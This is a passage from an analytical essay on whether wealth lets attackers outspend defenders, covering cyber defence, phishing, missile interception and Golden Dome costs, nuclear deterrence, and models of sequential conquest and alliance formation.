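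Bono doesn't claim that the attacker must win. Under certain restrictions on how h and δ change, the race settles at the same levels of investment wherever it starts. If the discount is small, the attacker may stop investing altogether, and if it is large, both sides keep spending heavily. These results are theoretical. Bono doesn't measure how fast real defences lose their value, and the figures above come from formulas chosen for simplicity. The model therefore gives a reason why an early advantage can erode, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

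Defenders can use the same AI to attack their own systems and repair the flaws they find. Bono accepts that this reduces the discount but thinks it can't remove it. An attacker can use a new trick at once, while a defender has to check that a repair doesn't break anything, interrupt a service or cause problems with other software. A hospital, for example, can't switch off its scanners whenever someone finds a flaw in them. Mozilla shipped 423 repairs to Firefox in a month, which is some evidence against a strong version of this argument, but Mozilla controls its own program and has plenty of engineers. Its change to the sandbox also shows that some defences can withstand a determined search.

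Bono also considers defenders with many systems to watch, such as email, laptops and servers. Suppose the first unit of attack has half the effect of the first unit of defence when there is only one system. With ten systems and a security team of fixed size, each system gets a tenth of the team's attention, so the first unit of attack has five times the effect of the first unit of defence. If warnings from each system are half as useful for protecting the others as for protecting that system, that multiple falls to about 0.9. If they are equally useful for all systems, it returns to 0.5, however many systems there are.

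Shared warnings therefore provide some of the benefit of a mobile reserve, because a defender who quickly learns where the attack is doesn't need to be equally strong everywhere. But Bono notes that if an intruder tampers with a supplier's software, customers install the tampered version themselves, and shared warnings help only once the intruder starts to use its access.

Organisations can also share warnings, but each bears the burden of sharing and gets only part of the benefit. Bono therefore expects them to share too little and to spend too much on private defences that merely send attackers to someone else. He hasn't derived this from a full model with many defenders. If he is right, poorer organisations suffer because richer neighbours divert attackers towards them and tell them too little about coming attacks.

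### Unpatched systems and deceived people

Software repairs can help the poor more than most defences do. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, a village school gets the same repair as a bank, and neither has to pay for finding the flaw. A poor party can therefore have a nearly sufficient defence against one kind of attack even if it couldn't produce that defence itself. But the party has to install the repair, and its other programs may come from makers who never look for flaws.

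Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats everyone with an interest in repairing flaws as a single defender, so a flaw is harmless as soon as any of them finds it. In practice, some users update late, so Mozilla usually keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after repairing it. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

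In an organisation with 1,000 computers, each one without the repair is a separate point of attack. If 98 per cent of them install an update within a month, 20 are still vulnerable, and an intruder may need only one. The number of openings is still finite, and the organisation can close them by keeping a list of its machines and updating them automatically. Equipment whose maker has gone out of business is the hardest to protect, since no one will write the repair. The owner has to replace it or disconnect it from the network.

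Attacks that deceive people are harder to defend against. In *phishing*, an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into revealing a password or paying a false invoice. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave this kind of attack to future work, and it doesn't fit their conditions well. A programmer can repair a software flaw once for everyone, but a clerk who has learnt to recognise one false invoice may still believe the next. Attackers can keep writing new messages, so the defender has no fixed list to work through.

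Suppose a company has 500 employees, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of falling for a given message. If the attacker sends it to all of them, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will fall for it. Training that cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent reduces the company's risk to 39 per cent. But if the attacker sends everyone ten different messages, each with the same independent chance of success, the risk returns to 99 per cent. An attacker that can write convincing messages cheaply can overcome this defence by sending more of them.

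The defender does better to limit what a deceived person can do. An attacker may have unlimited lies to tell, but a company has only so many ways to pay money out. It can require a second employee to confirm every new bank account by telephoning a number already on file. A perfect forgery of the director's email then fails, because the payment no longer depends on whether the email looks genuine. The attacker could still deceive both employees or bribe one of them, but would have fewer methods to try, and the company can list them.

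## Can missile defences and nuclear deterrents be outspent?

A country can stop an invasion of any size by covering every crossing on its border, but a missile defence has to grow with the number of missiles, because each missile needs at least one interceptor of its own and interceptors sometimes miss. A poor state may rely on a few nuclear missiles to deter a rich one, so a rich state that can stop those few takes away the poor state's protection.

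### The arithmetic of interception

Suppose A missiles face D interceptors, and the defender aims the same number of interceptors at each missile. Each interceptor has an independent chance P of destroying its missile, and every missile that gets through hits its target. The expected number of hits is then

A(1 − P)^(D/A)

Garfinkel and Dafoe base this formula on a model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. If P is 0.5, a missile targeted by two interceptors has a 25 per cent chance of getting through. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors therefore score 2.5 hits on average. If both sides have ten times as many weapons, with 100 missiles against 200 interceptors, the average also rises tenfold, to 25 hits.

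A defender that wants to hold the expected number of hits to one needs more interceptors per missile as the attack grows:

| Missiles | Interceptors needed (P = 0.5) | Interceptors per missile | Extra interceptors for one more missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 664 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | 10.0 | 11.4 |

Better interceptors lower these numbers, but the defender still needs more interceptors per missile as the attack grows. At P = 0.8, the defender needs about 14 interceptors against 10 missiles and 286 against 100, which is twice as many per missile.

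The formula also overstates how well the defence works, because it assumes that interceptors fail independently. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker's decoys fool every interceptor at once, a hundred missiles will score at least ten hits on average, however many interceptors the defender has. The defender's effect limit is therefore too low for safety.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides to favour the attacker at every level, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they blocked every path to a warship. For invasions and software flaws, by contrast, they found that growth eventually favours the defender.

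Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about drones. A defending drone can hover in one place, coordinate closely with others and take on several attackers in turn, so a swarm might fill the air around a ship in a way that interceptor missiles can't. They cite a scenario by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan in which millions of cheap explosive drones attack an aircraft carrier and its escorts. If the defending swarm can saturate the airspace, larger swarms would help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain, and note that guns may matter more than defending drones.

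A ship may not be safe even when defending drones fill the air around it. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and each destroys one attacker by ramming it. An attacker that sends 5,000 drones in waves gets through unless the ship can launch about 4,000 replacements, so the side with more drones still wins. Defending drones that shoot and survive would avoid this problem as long as their ammunition lasted.

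### The price of offsetting one more missile

The *cost-exchange ratio* is the attacker's cost of getting one more weapon through, divided by the defender's cost of offsetting it. A ratio below 1 favours the attacker. In the table, when an attacker with 100 missiles adds one more, the defender must add about eight interceptors. If missiles and interceptors cost the same, the ratio is about 1 to 8. If a missile costs twenty times as much as an interceptor, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1, which favours the defender.

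In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan's government planned the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against Soviet missiles that would be partly based in space. Paul Nitze, one of his arms-control advisers, demanded that each addition to any such defence cost less than the additional attack it offset. If a defence fails *Nitze's criterion*, the other side can restore its threat for less than the defender spent to remove it.

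The criterion is a good guide to a race between equals, but a much richer defender can succeed without meeting it. If an interceptor costs as much as a missile, limiting 100 missiles to one expected hit takes 6.6 times the attacker's spending, which a country with fifty times the attacker's budget can afford. Meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee safety either, because a rich enough attacker can still outspend the defender. The cost ratio determines how much richer one side must be to win by outspending the other, but a sufficient defence would work however rich the attacker was.

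In a single battle, the value of the target matters more than the cost of the missile relative to the drone. A ship's captain is right to fire a $2 million missile at a $20,000 drone to save a $2 billion ship. But if the enemy sends 100 of these drones a day, it spends $2 million daily while the defender spends $200 million, and the defender may run out of missiles well before it runs out of money.

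### American estimates from the 1960s

American officials tried to calculate such ratios for nuclear war long before Nitze's criterion. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), by the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined whether the United States could keep a given share of its population alive despite determined Soviet efforts to overcome its defences. It expressed the answer as American spending per dollar of Soviet spending, the inverse of the cost-exchange ratio. The study treated fallout shelters as the first purchase because they saved so many lives for their cost. It put the price of 240 million shelter places at $5.2 billion.

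Two years later Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, compared two larger programmes in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He estimated that a light defence of 25 cities would cost $10.3 billion above existing plans, and that a heavy defence of 52 cities would cost $19.8 billion, plus $0.3 billion a year to run. Both included civil defence and defence against bombers. He assumed that the Soviet Union could restore its ability to retaliate with 200 mobile missiles against the light defence, at a ten-year cost of about $10 billion, or 650 against the heavy one, at about $20 billion.

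Over ten years, the light defence therefore cost about as much as the Soviet response to it. Moving up to the heavy defence would have cost the United States another $12.5 billion and the Soviet Union another $10 billion, a ratio of 0.8. This narrowly fails Nitze's criterion, but the United States was the richer country.

The same memorandum gives a far more lopsided cost ratio for a Soviet defence. An extensive Soviet system would have cost the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. McNamara thought the United States could still inflict enough damage if it bought Poseidon, a new submarine missile, and fitted its land-based missiles with devices to get past the defence. These purchases would have cost about $3.4 billion over five years, less than a seventh of the Soviet cost.

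Part of the difference is probably that the United States could put Poseidon missiles, which carried several warheads, into submarines it already had, while the Soviet Union would have had to build new missiles that could survive an American attack. Cost-exchange ratios therefore depend on what each side already owns. These ratios were also one government's estimates, for weapons that nobody had used in a nuclear war.

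McNamara turned down the city defence because of its cost, its limited effect and the uncertainty of the Soviet response. He also rejected the more ambitious aim of keeping American deaths very low whatever the Soviet Union did, which he considered probably infeasible. Civil defence had diminishing returns. Another $800 million for shelters would have saved 3 to 4 per cent of the population, and the next $1 billion less than 1 per cent.

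### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a defence against missiles of every kind, from Russia and China as well as from weaker states. His government later named it Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

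Most of that money would go on interceptors in orbit. They would attack missiles during the *boost phase*, the first three to five minutes of flight, while the rocket is still burning. The defence website TWZ quotes the CBO's reasoning in *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Satellites in low orbit can't stay above one place, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. The United States would need 7,800 interceptors to keep 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Each would cost $22 million and last about five years, and the whole layer would cost $743 billion over 20 years.

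That is about $74 billion for each missile the layer can engage at once. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of missiles, then even when an adversary pays $1 billion for an additional missile, the United States has to spend 74 times as much to counter it. The defender has to spread its interceptors round the world, while the attacker can fire all its missiles together. Cheaper rockets would hardly help, because launches account for less than 5 per cent of the layer's cost.

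Defense One (2026) reports that the CBO's system would cost $448 billion without interceptors in orbit. The remaining layers include 180 long-range interceptors at three sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The United States now has 44, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, and even a moderate attack would overwhelm them.

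According to the interception formula, if each interceptor has a 50% chance of success, 44 interceptors can limit an attack of about 12 warheads to one expected hit, and 180 can do the same for an attack of about 35. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in early 2026. Limiting an attack of that size to one expected hit would take about 16,400 interceptors. The CBO likewise concludes that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the system it analysed, though the system could fully engage an attack by a country such as North Korea.

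General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the CBO isn't pricing what he is building. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems, and outsiders can't check his because the Pentagon has kept most of the design secret. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has put the cost at between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors in orbit.

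Guetlein has since described a narrower aim than the president's order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September that the priority was to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The first stage would use existing technology and be ready by 2028, and the second would add newer weapons by 2035. Wealth helps a defender most against rogue states. Such a state may have only a few missiles, and the United States can afford to spend many times as much on stopping them. But the CBO warns that the state might respond by building more missiles or better decoys.

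Guetlein has also said of the interceptors in orbit, "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production," according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. This condition is weaker than Nitze's criterion, because a defence can fit within the American budget and still cost far more than the missiles that would overcome it.

Even the smaller programme may not get its money. In August 2026, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end without more funding. In November, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a Republican-led committee had cut the request. The committee objected to the programme's reliance on a special budget procedure, so the cut is poor evidence that Congress thinks the defence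 is too easy to overcome.

### How much destruction is enough?

A nuclear deterrent only has to threaten more damage in retaliation than an attacker would accept, not block the attack, and there is a limit to how much more damage extra warheads can do. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked on the calculations under McNamara, published the Pentagon's estimates of the damage to the Soviet Union in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Each warhead has the explosive power of a million tons of TNT, and the first column counts only warheads that reach their targets.

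| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

The first 100 warheads destroy 59 per cent of industry and the next 100 another 13 per cent. Going from 200 to 400 adds 4 percentage points, and the 1,200 warheads after that add only one. Industry is concentrated in a few large cities, so later warheads fall on smaller places or on ruins. Industrial damage therefore has something close to an effect limit at about 400 warheads. Deaths also rise more slowly as warheads are added, but they reach no clear limit within the table.

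McNamara's department had to choose a point on these curves. In an early memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, McNamara suggested that the ability to destroy about 25 per cent of the Soviet population and more than two-thirds of its industry would deter a deliberate attack. The later standard was the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. Enthoven and Smith called this standard a "judgment" that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted, in a passage quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book. According to the table, 200 delivered warheads would meet the later standard.

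The standard depends on an assumption about how much loss Soviet leaders would tolerate. Deterring a government that would give up a war to avoid losing one city takes far fewer warheads than deterring one that would accept the loss of ten. The useful number of warheads therefore depends on the opponent's values as well as its geography.

A rich state's wealth stops mattering once a poor opponent is certain to be able to deliver enough warheads to cause unacceptable damage. Suppose that 100 warheads would do more damage than the rich state would accept for any prize. If the poor state has 100 that are certain to arrive, the rich state gains no safety by increasing its own arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 10,000. The poor state can stop at 100, even if it could never afford 1,000.

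The threat of retaliation differs from a sufficient defence because the rich state can still destroy the poor one, though not without losing much of its own country. Retaliation prevents domination if defeating an enemy means gaining something from the war, but not if it only means destroying the enemy, which a government that didn't care about its own losses could still do.

### Surviving a first strike

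The example assumed that all 100 warheads would arrive. A richer state can try to prevent that with *counterforce*, meaning weapons that destroy the other side's weapons, and with missile defence. If a first strike destroys a share s of the poor state's N warheads, and defences stop a share d of the rest, the number that arrive is

N(1 − s)(1 − d)

If the rich state can destroy 80% of the poor state's warheads before launch and intercept half of the rest, the poor state must start with 500 warheads for 50 to arrive. If the rich state raises those shares to 90% and 75%, the poor state must start with 2,000. The number the poor state must build can therefore keep rising even though the limit on useful destruction fixes how many must arrive.

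Counterforce strikes and missile defence also make each other more effective. If 100 warheads face 180 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping its target, about 29 warheads get through. But if a first strike destroys 80 of the 100, the defender can aim nine interceptors at each of the remaining 20, and the expected number that get through falls to 0.04. A defence that would fail against an intact arsenal may therefore work against what remains after a first strike. So China or Russia could reasonably worry about a system that its builders intend only for rogue states.

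Counterforce targets also increase as the other side builds, because every new missile silo is another target, whereas the number of large cities changes slowly. If destroying a silo takes two warheads and each missile carries one, the attacker must buy two missiles for every one the other side adds. An attacker whose missiles carry several warheads needs fewer. McNamara considered a future Soviet force of 150 large missiles with six accurate warheads each. Those 900 warheads would have been nearly enough to aim one at each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos.

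McNamara compared the ten-year costs of Minuteman and Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, in millions of dollars per thousand pounds of payload.

| Missile | In the inventory | On alert and reliable | Surviving a light attack | Surviving a heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II, in silos | 4.5 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| Polaris A-3, in submarines | 14.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

The Minuteman figures imply that about 90 per cent of the alert missiles survive the light attack and 10 per cent survive the heavy one. Silos cost less per surviving missile than submarines as long as more than about a fifth of the silo missiles survive. Under a heavier attack, submarines cost less, because their cost per surviving missile doesn't rise when the attacker buys more warheads. To threaten submarines, the attacker has to learn how to find them.

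That gives a poorer state one reply to counterforce. It can also put missiles on trucks and keep them moving, spread its warheads among more silos or protect the silos with interceptors. McNamara put the cost of defending the Minuteman silos at about $5.3 billion over five years, roughly half the investment needed for the light defence of 25 cities. Silos are also easier to defend than cities, because a deterrent can survive the loss of many silos, while one failed interception may destroy a city.

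A state can also plan to fire its missiles before the attacker's warheads land. This saves money on protection but risks starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

The attacker also has to succeed almost completely. If counterforce and defences together stop 99 per cent of 300 warheads, three still arrive. A government can't rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so it can't be sure of stopping even that many.

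McNamara's projections show how difficult it was for the richer side to outspend a nuclear deterrent. For 1971 he expected the United States to have 1,045 long-range land missiles and the Soviet Union 660 to 1,000. He expected the United States to have 656 submarine missiles and the Soviet Union 127 to 244. Yet he estimated that 28 per cent of Americans would die even if the United States struck first. Enthoven and Smith also report that deaths on both sides would have been very high with no missile defence, with 25 defended cities or with 52.

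But the weaker side had to buy the right forces. McNamara also imagined a Soviet Union that relied on a few large missiles, its submarines and its older weapons. On assumptions that a very cautious Soviet planner might make, an American first strike would have left that force able to kill less than 10 per cent of Americans. To do better, the Soviet Union would have had to either increase its budget or spend more of it on protecting its missiles and accept less payload.

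China was in a much worse position. It had one submarine that could carry ballistic missiles, and the voyage to American waters took 40 to 45 days. McNamara expected that the US Navy could sink it on the way. A poor state can therefore own nuclear weapons without a secure deterrent, and it may not be able to afford quiet submarines or enough mobile launchers.

Hidden missiles can also become vulnerable if the other side gets better at searching for them. McNamara thought that improving American anti-submarine defences might discourage the Soviet Union from relying on submarines, and some analysts now expect AI to make hidden missiles cheaper to find. If they are right, the cost of each surviving submarine missile will rise as the attacker spends more, as it already does for missiles in silos.

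### Do governments stop at the limit?

Governments have often bought far more weapons than the damage curves seem to justify. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He estimated that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. The alert force could therefore lose four weapons in five and still do that much damage. A cautious planner might want such a margin in case of a surprise attack, missile failures or improved defences.

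Domestic politics also affected the total. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, quotes McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, on why McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Bundy wrote that McNamara wanted a number large enough for Congress and couldn't show that strategy required it. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. Even if McNamara didn't derive his number from his damage standard, the standard may have helped him resist the larger ones.

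Later reductions fit the idea of a limit better. The American stockpile fell from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000 in 2023, even though the country grew much richer and could have afforded to keep more. But treaties, the end of the Cold War and more accurate missiles also contributed, so the decline doesn't prove that governments had accepted a limit on useful destruction.

By 2026, Russia, China and North Korea were all increasing their arsenals, according to the Atlantic Council's *Forward Defense in-depth analysis*, a collection of reports and policy briefs. In one of them, Paul Amato argues that the end of New START gives the United States an opportunity to expand its nuclear force and deter both Russia and China. In another, Kingston Reif accepts that Russia and China might act together but warns against arsenal growth that would be counterproductive and take money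 from other defence needs.

If the United States wanted only to threaten the cities and industry of two opponents, and needed 200 delivered warheads for each, 400 would have to arrive. New START allowed it nearly four times that many, so the case for expansion needs another reason. Planners may fear that too few warheads would survive a joint attack. They may also want to target the new Russian and Chinese missiles, in which case the number of useful warheads rises whenever Russia or China builds more missiles.

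Growth in a smaller arsenal is also ambiguous evidence of a state's aims. A state that expects an enemy first strike to destroy 90 per cent of its missiles may need ten times as many as it wants to deliver, even if it accepts that further destruction is useless. The types of weapon it buys are better evidence of its aims than the number. Mobile launchers and submarines mainly help a force survive, while large numbers of accurate warheads on vulnerable missiles are more useful for striking first.

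Analysts disagree about missile defence in the same way. Henry Obering argues in the Atlantic Council's collection that political support and better technology make a comprehensive defence more feasible than ever. Ankit Panda argues that such a defence would strain American resources and risk prompting adversaries to build more weapons. The CBO judges that Russia and China could overwhelm the system it examined with the forces they already have, but might still build more missiles to make sure they keep that ability.

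## Can one strong party defeat many weaker ones in turn?

A state too weak to defeat all its neighbours together may still defeat them one at a time, if it can use what it captures from each against the next. The neighbours can stop it by joining forces, but an alliance that forms too late may be too small. If a limit on useful weapons lets each neighbour hold out alone, they may not need an alliance.

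### One state with 40 units and five with 20

Suppose one state has 40 units of arms and five others have 20 each. The defensive advantage θ is 1.5, there is no effect limit, and the winner of a war takes over the loser's resources without losses of its own. By the two-party condition, 20 defending units offset 30 attacking ones, so the strong state can conquer any of its neighbours. It then has 60 units for the next war and 80 for the one after that. If the others never help one another, it can conquer all five in turn.

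The survivors could instead pool their forces, either to resist the strong state or to attack it.

| States already conquered | Strong state's units | Survivors' units | Can the survivors hold? | Can the survivors defeat the strong state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | Yes (150 against 40) | Yes (100 against 60) |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | Yes (120 against 60) | No (80 against 90) |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | Yes (90 against 80) | No (60 against 120) |
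| 3 | 100 | 40 | No (60 against 100) | No (40 against 150) |

After two conquests, the three remaining weaker states can still save themselves by allying, but after a third conquest the last two can't. The weaker states would have to attack before the first conquest to remove the threat. In general, the strong state can beat all the others together once it holds more than θ/(1 + θ) of all resources. That share is 50 per cent if θ is 1, 60 per cent if it is 1.5 and 75 per cent if it is 3.

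Conquered land may also yield less than it did before the war. If the strong state could use only a quarter of what it seized, it would have 55 units after three conquests, and the last two states could still defend themselves.

Now suppose that only 30 units on each side can fight on any one front. The first attack fails, because 20 defenders offset all 30 attackers. Even if the strong state bought or inherited four of its neighbours and had 120 units, it could use only 30 against the fifth, which would hold out alone.

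This example leaves no margin, since a limit of 31 would let the strong state conquer each neighbour in turn. But an ally could then save a threatened neighbour by sending one unit, because 21 defenders offset 31.5 attackers. This works only if the ally has room to fight, which the extra archers lacked at the castle because its ramparts were already full.

### Several fronts and an army at home

An effect limit usually applies to each front separately, so an attacker with more units than it can use on one front can open another. Suppose the limit is again 30 units per front, and each of the five weaker states has 18 units, which can offset 27 of the attacker's. No state can hold alone against 30. An attacker with 40 units can reach the limit on only one front, and the allies can hold that front by sending 2 units to the state under attack. An attacker with 150 units can reach the limit on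 all five fronts. The allies would then need 20 units on each, or 100 in all, but they have only 90, so at least one state falls.

So when the defenders depend on one another's help, an attacker again gains from having more wealth than it can usefully spend on one front. Attacking everyone at once also means that no state can learn from another's defeat before it is attacked itself. But if each state had 20 units of its own, the 150 attacking units would fail on every front.

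The analysis so far assumes that the strong state sends its whole army abroad. In the original example, with no limit, it needs just over 30 of its 40 units to conquer a neighbour. The remaining 10 can offset an attack of only 15, so any other neighbour could invade with its 20. The strong state needs about 13 units at home to guard against one such neighbour, or more than 43 in all, and more than 83 in all to guard against the other four acting together. A state with 40 units may therefore be unable to attack anyone safely, even if its neighbours have no alliance and each simply takes any opportunity to invade.

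In *Survival of the Weakest*, Levine and Modica (2022) give the example of Napoleon's march on Moscow in 1812. While Napoleon's army was committed in Russia, the British general Wellington invaded French-dominated Spain.

### How the limit can protect an aggressor

An effect limit helps whoever is defending, including a state that has just seized its neighbour's land. Suppose the strong state conquers one neighbour by surprise, before the victim has assembled its army. The other four neighbours have 80 units between them and want to liberate the lost territory. If they can reach it only through one pass with room for 30 units, a garrison of 20 stops them. Without the limit, the conqueror would need about 53 units to hold the territory, so the limit frees about 33 for use elsewhere.

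The conqueror is worse off if its enemies can come from several directions. With four passes, the allies can use all 80 units at once. If the conqueror can't tell where they will concentrate, it needs 20 units in each pass, or 80 in all, but it has only 60. A limit on each front therefore protects a conqueror in a corner of the map more than one in the middle.

Fortifications have a similar double effect in Levine and Modica's model. Two societies fight over land, and an attack succeeds with probability

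b + α(a − [(1 − φ)d + φ])

Here a and d are the attacker's and the defender's efforts, each between 0 and 1, and α is how strongly the outcome depends on effort. φ is the quality of the fortifications, and b depends on outside powers. If φ is 0, the defence is only as good as the defender's effort. If φ is 1, the defence is as strong as full effort would make it, even if the defender makes no effort. For example, if α is 0.4, the attacker's effort is 0.5 and the defender's is 0.1, perfect fortifications cut the attacker's chance by 36 percentage points.

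Extra defenders also add little when walls are strong. About 1,000 people at Masada, a fortress in Judaea, held out against Rome until some 15,000 soldiers overcame them. Levine and Modica doubt that 2,000 or 3,000 defenders would have done much better. The same formula applies when a conquered people revolts, with the occupier as the defender. Good walls let an occupier hold a country with little effort, just as they would have let its former rulers keep the occupier out.

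### When conquest pays

A state that can conquer its neighbours may not want to take the risk. In *The Strategy of Conquest* (2017), Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch model this choice among neighbouring kingdoms. In each round, a randomly chosen ruler can stay at peace or attack a series of neighbours. A ruler who attacks uses all his resources, and the winner takes the loser's whole kingdom, along with its borders. The game ends when every ruler prefers peace. The basic version has no effect limit, defensive advantage, alliances or cost of war.

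The result depends on m, the decisiveness of war. If a ruler with 40 units fights one with 20 at m = 2, the richer ruler wins 80 per cent of the time and ends with 48 units on average, so he gains. At m = 0.5, he wins only 59 per cent of the time and ends with 35 units on average, so he loses and the poorer ruler gains. At m = 1, neither gains on average.

These differences compound over a series of wars. The table shows the formula's results for a ruler with 40 units who attacks five rulers with 20 units each, one after another.

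| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning the first war | Chance of winning all five | Average units at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12% | 17 |
| 1 | 67% | 29% | 40 |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 89 |
| 4 | 94% | 92% | 129 |

If only 20 units on each side could fight, every war would be an even contest whatever the value of m. The ruler would then win all five wars only about 3 per cent of the time, because the land he gained in one war wouldn't help him in the next.

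Without a limit, and with m above 1, Dziubiński and colleagues find that even the poorest rulers attack as soon as they can while at least three rulers are left. Suppose three rulers have 20 units each and m is 2. A ruler who attacks the other two in turn has a 40 per cent chance of beating both. If he waits until one of them has absorbed the other, his chance falls to 20 per cent. If every kingdom can be reached from every other, fighting continues until one ruler has everything. This agrees with Hirshleifer's finding that anarchy lasts only when m is low, but the rulers in this model look ahead.

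If decisiveness (m) is below 1, rulers do better by waiting, and several kingdoms, including weak ones, can survive in peace. Each ruler holds back because the first war would set off others until only one ruler was left. But if one kingdom is very rich, the others will fight over it, and again only one ruler will be left. In examples with ten kingdoms and randomly chosen resources, peace was more common when the kingdoms were similar in wealth.

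Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear evidence of which case fits real wars, though they cite the Prussian general Clausewitz, who judged from the Napoleonic wars that an army twice as large as its opponent almost never lost. At m = 2 such an army would lose one time in five, so his judgement suggests that m is higher. But he was writing about battles, and a state can lose a battle without losing its independence.

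When m is high, a ruler's prospects depend on his neighbours' wealth as well as his own. A ruler with 20 units can take a neighbour with 15 and then use the combined 35 against the next kingdom, which has 30. A ruler with 30 units between two neighbours with 40 each can't expect to beat either of them.

The basic model probably makes conquest look too easy, because a ruler can finish a series of wars before anyone else acts. In the example with one ruler at 40 and five at 20, even a weaker ruler would have a 29 per cent chance of conquering everyone at m = 2 if he moved first. Dziubiński and colleagues also tried a version in which a ruler can attack only one neighbour before the next attacker is picked at random. Every example they calculated with m of 2 or more still ended with a single ruler, but in those they examined in detail, the richest ruler did better than in the basic model.

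Losses in war can stop a strong party from defeating weaker ones in turn. Suppose each war destroys a fifth of the two sides' combined resources and m is 16, so the larger side nearly always wins. A ruler with 10 units won't attack a neighbour with 1, because winning would leave him with only 8.8. Such a neighbour can act as a *buffer state*, a small state that keeps two larger ones apart. In one example, a kingdom between rulers with 10 and 9 units keeps the peace if it has less than about 1.8 units and is the only route between them. If it grows richer than that, one of them attacks. Like the poor countries in McGuire's model, the buffer is safe because it isn't worth conquering.

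### Will the weaker states unite?

Dziubiński and colleagues also let the other rulers form a defensive alliance once they see who has the chance to attack. If m is very high and anyone can join, a ruler attacks only if he has more than half of all resources, the same threshold as in the first example with θ = 1.

An alliance may fail because its members can't reach one another. Suppose nine kingdoms lie in a line, and the middle one has 5 units while the others have 1 each. The four on the left can't send troops to the four on the right. The middle kingdom beats one group by 5 to 4, takes their 4 units, and then has 9 against the other group, although it began with only 5 of the 13. A θ of 1.5 would prevent this, because each group of four could then offset 6 units.

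In work from the 1980s on the balance of power, the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook also put the threshold at half. In their model, any coalition with more than half of all resources can take everything from the rest, which amounts to an extremely high m and no defensive advantage. A threatened state whose support could turn a losing coalition into a winning one can save itself by giving resources to another state until that state has exactly half. If the remaining states then unite, neither side can overcome the other.

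But states may not unite when they should, because each would rather let the others do the fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model in which equal parties fight over a prize, alone or in groups, with m = 1. Each member of a group chooses its own contribution, and the members of the winning group then fight one another over the prize.

If two of three parties form an alliance and win, they must then fight each other for the prize. Each ally can expect at most half of it but bears the full cost of its own effort, so neither contributes much, and together they beat the third party only 20 per cent of the time. After costs, each ally can expect to gain 3 per cent of the prize, compared with 11 per cent if all three fight separately.

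These figures probably overstate the problem for states facing a conqueror. A successful defensive alliance lets each member keep its own land, so the allies have less to fight over afterwards. A state may also stay in an alliance because it expects the others to leave if it leaves. But members are still tempted to leave the effort to others, and the table at the start shows how much damage a short delay can do.

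Higher decisiveness makes conquest more rewarding, but it also gives the conqueror's victims more to gain from fighting together. At m = 2, a joint force of 40 units counts for twice as much as two separate forces of 20, because 40² is 1,600 and 20² + 20² is 800. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report an earlier result by Skaperdas that, among three parties, two gain by allying only if their joint force counts for more than their two forces do separately.

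### How often one state has ruled a region

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, estimated what share of the time a single state had ruled each of several regions. They put it at about 72 per cent in China since 221 BCE, 87 per cent in ancient Egypt over 1,617 years and 84 per cent in Persia over 1,201 years. The main exceptions were India, and continental Europe after the fall of Rome.

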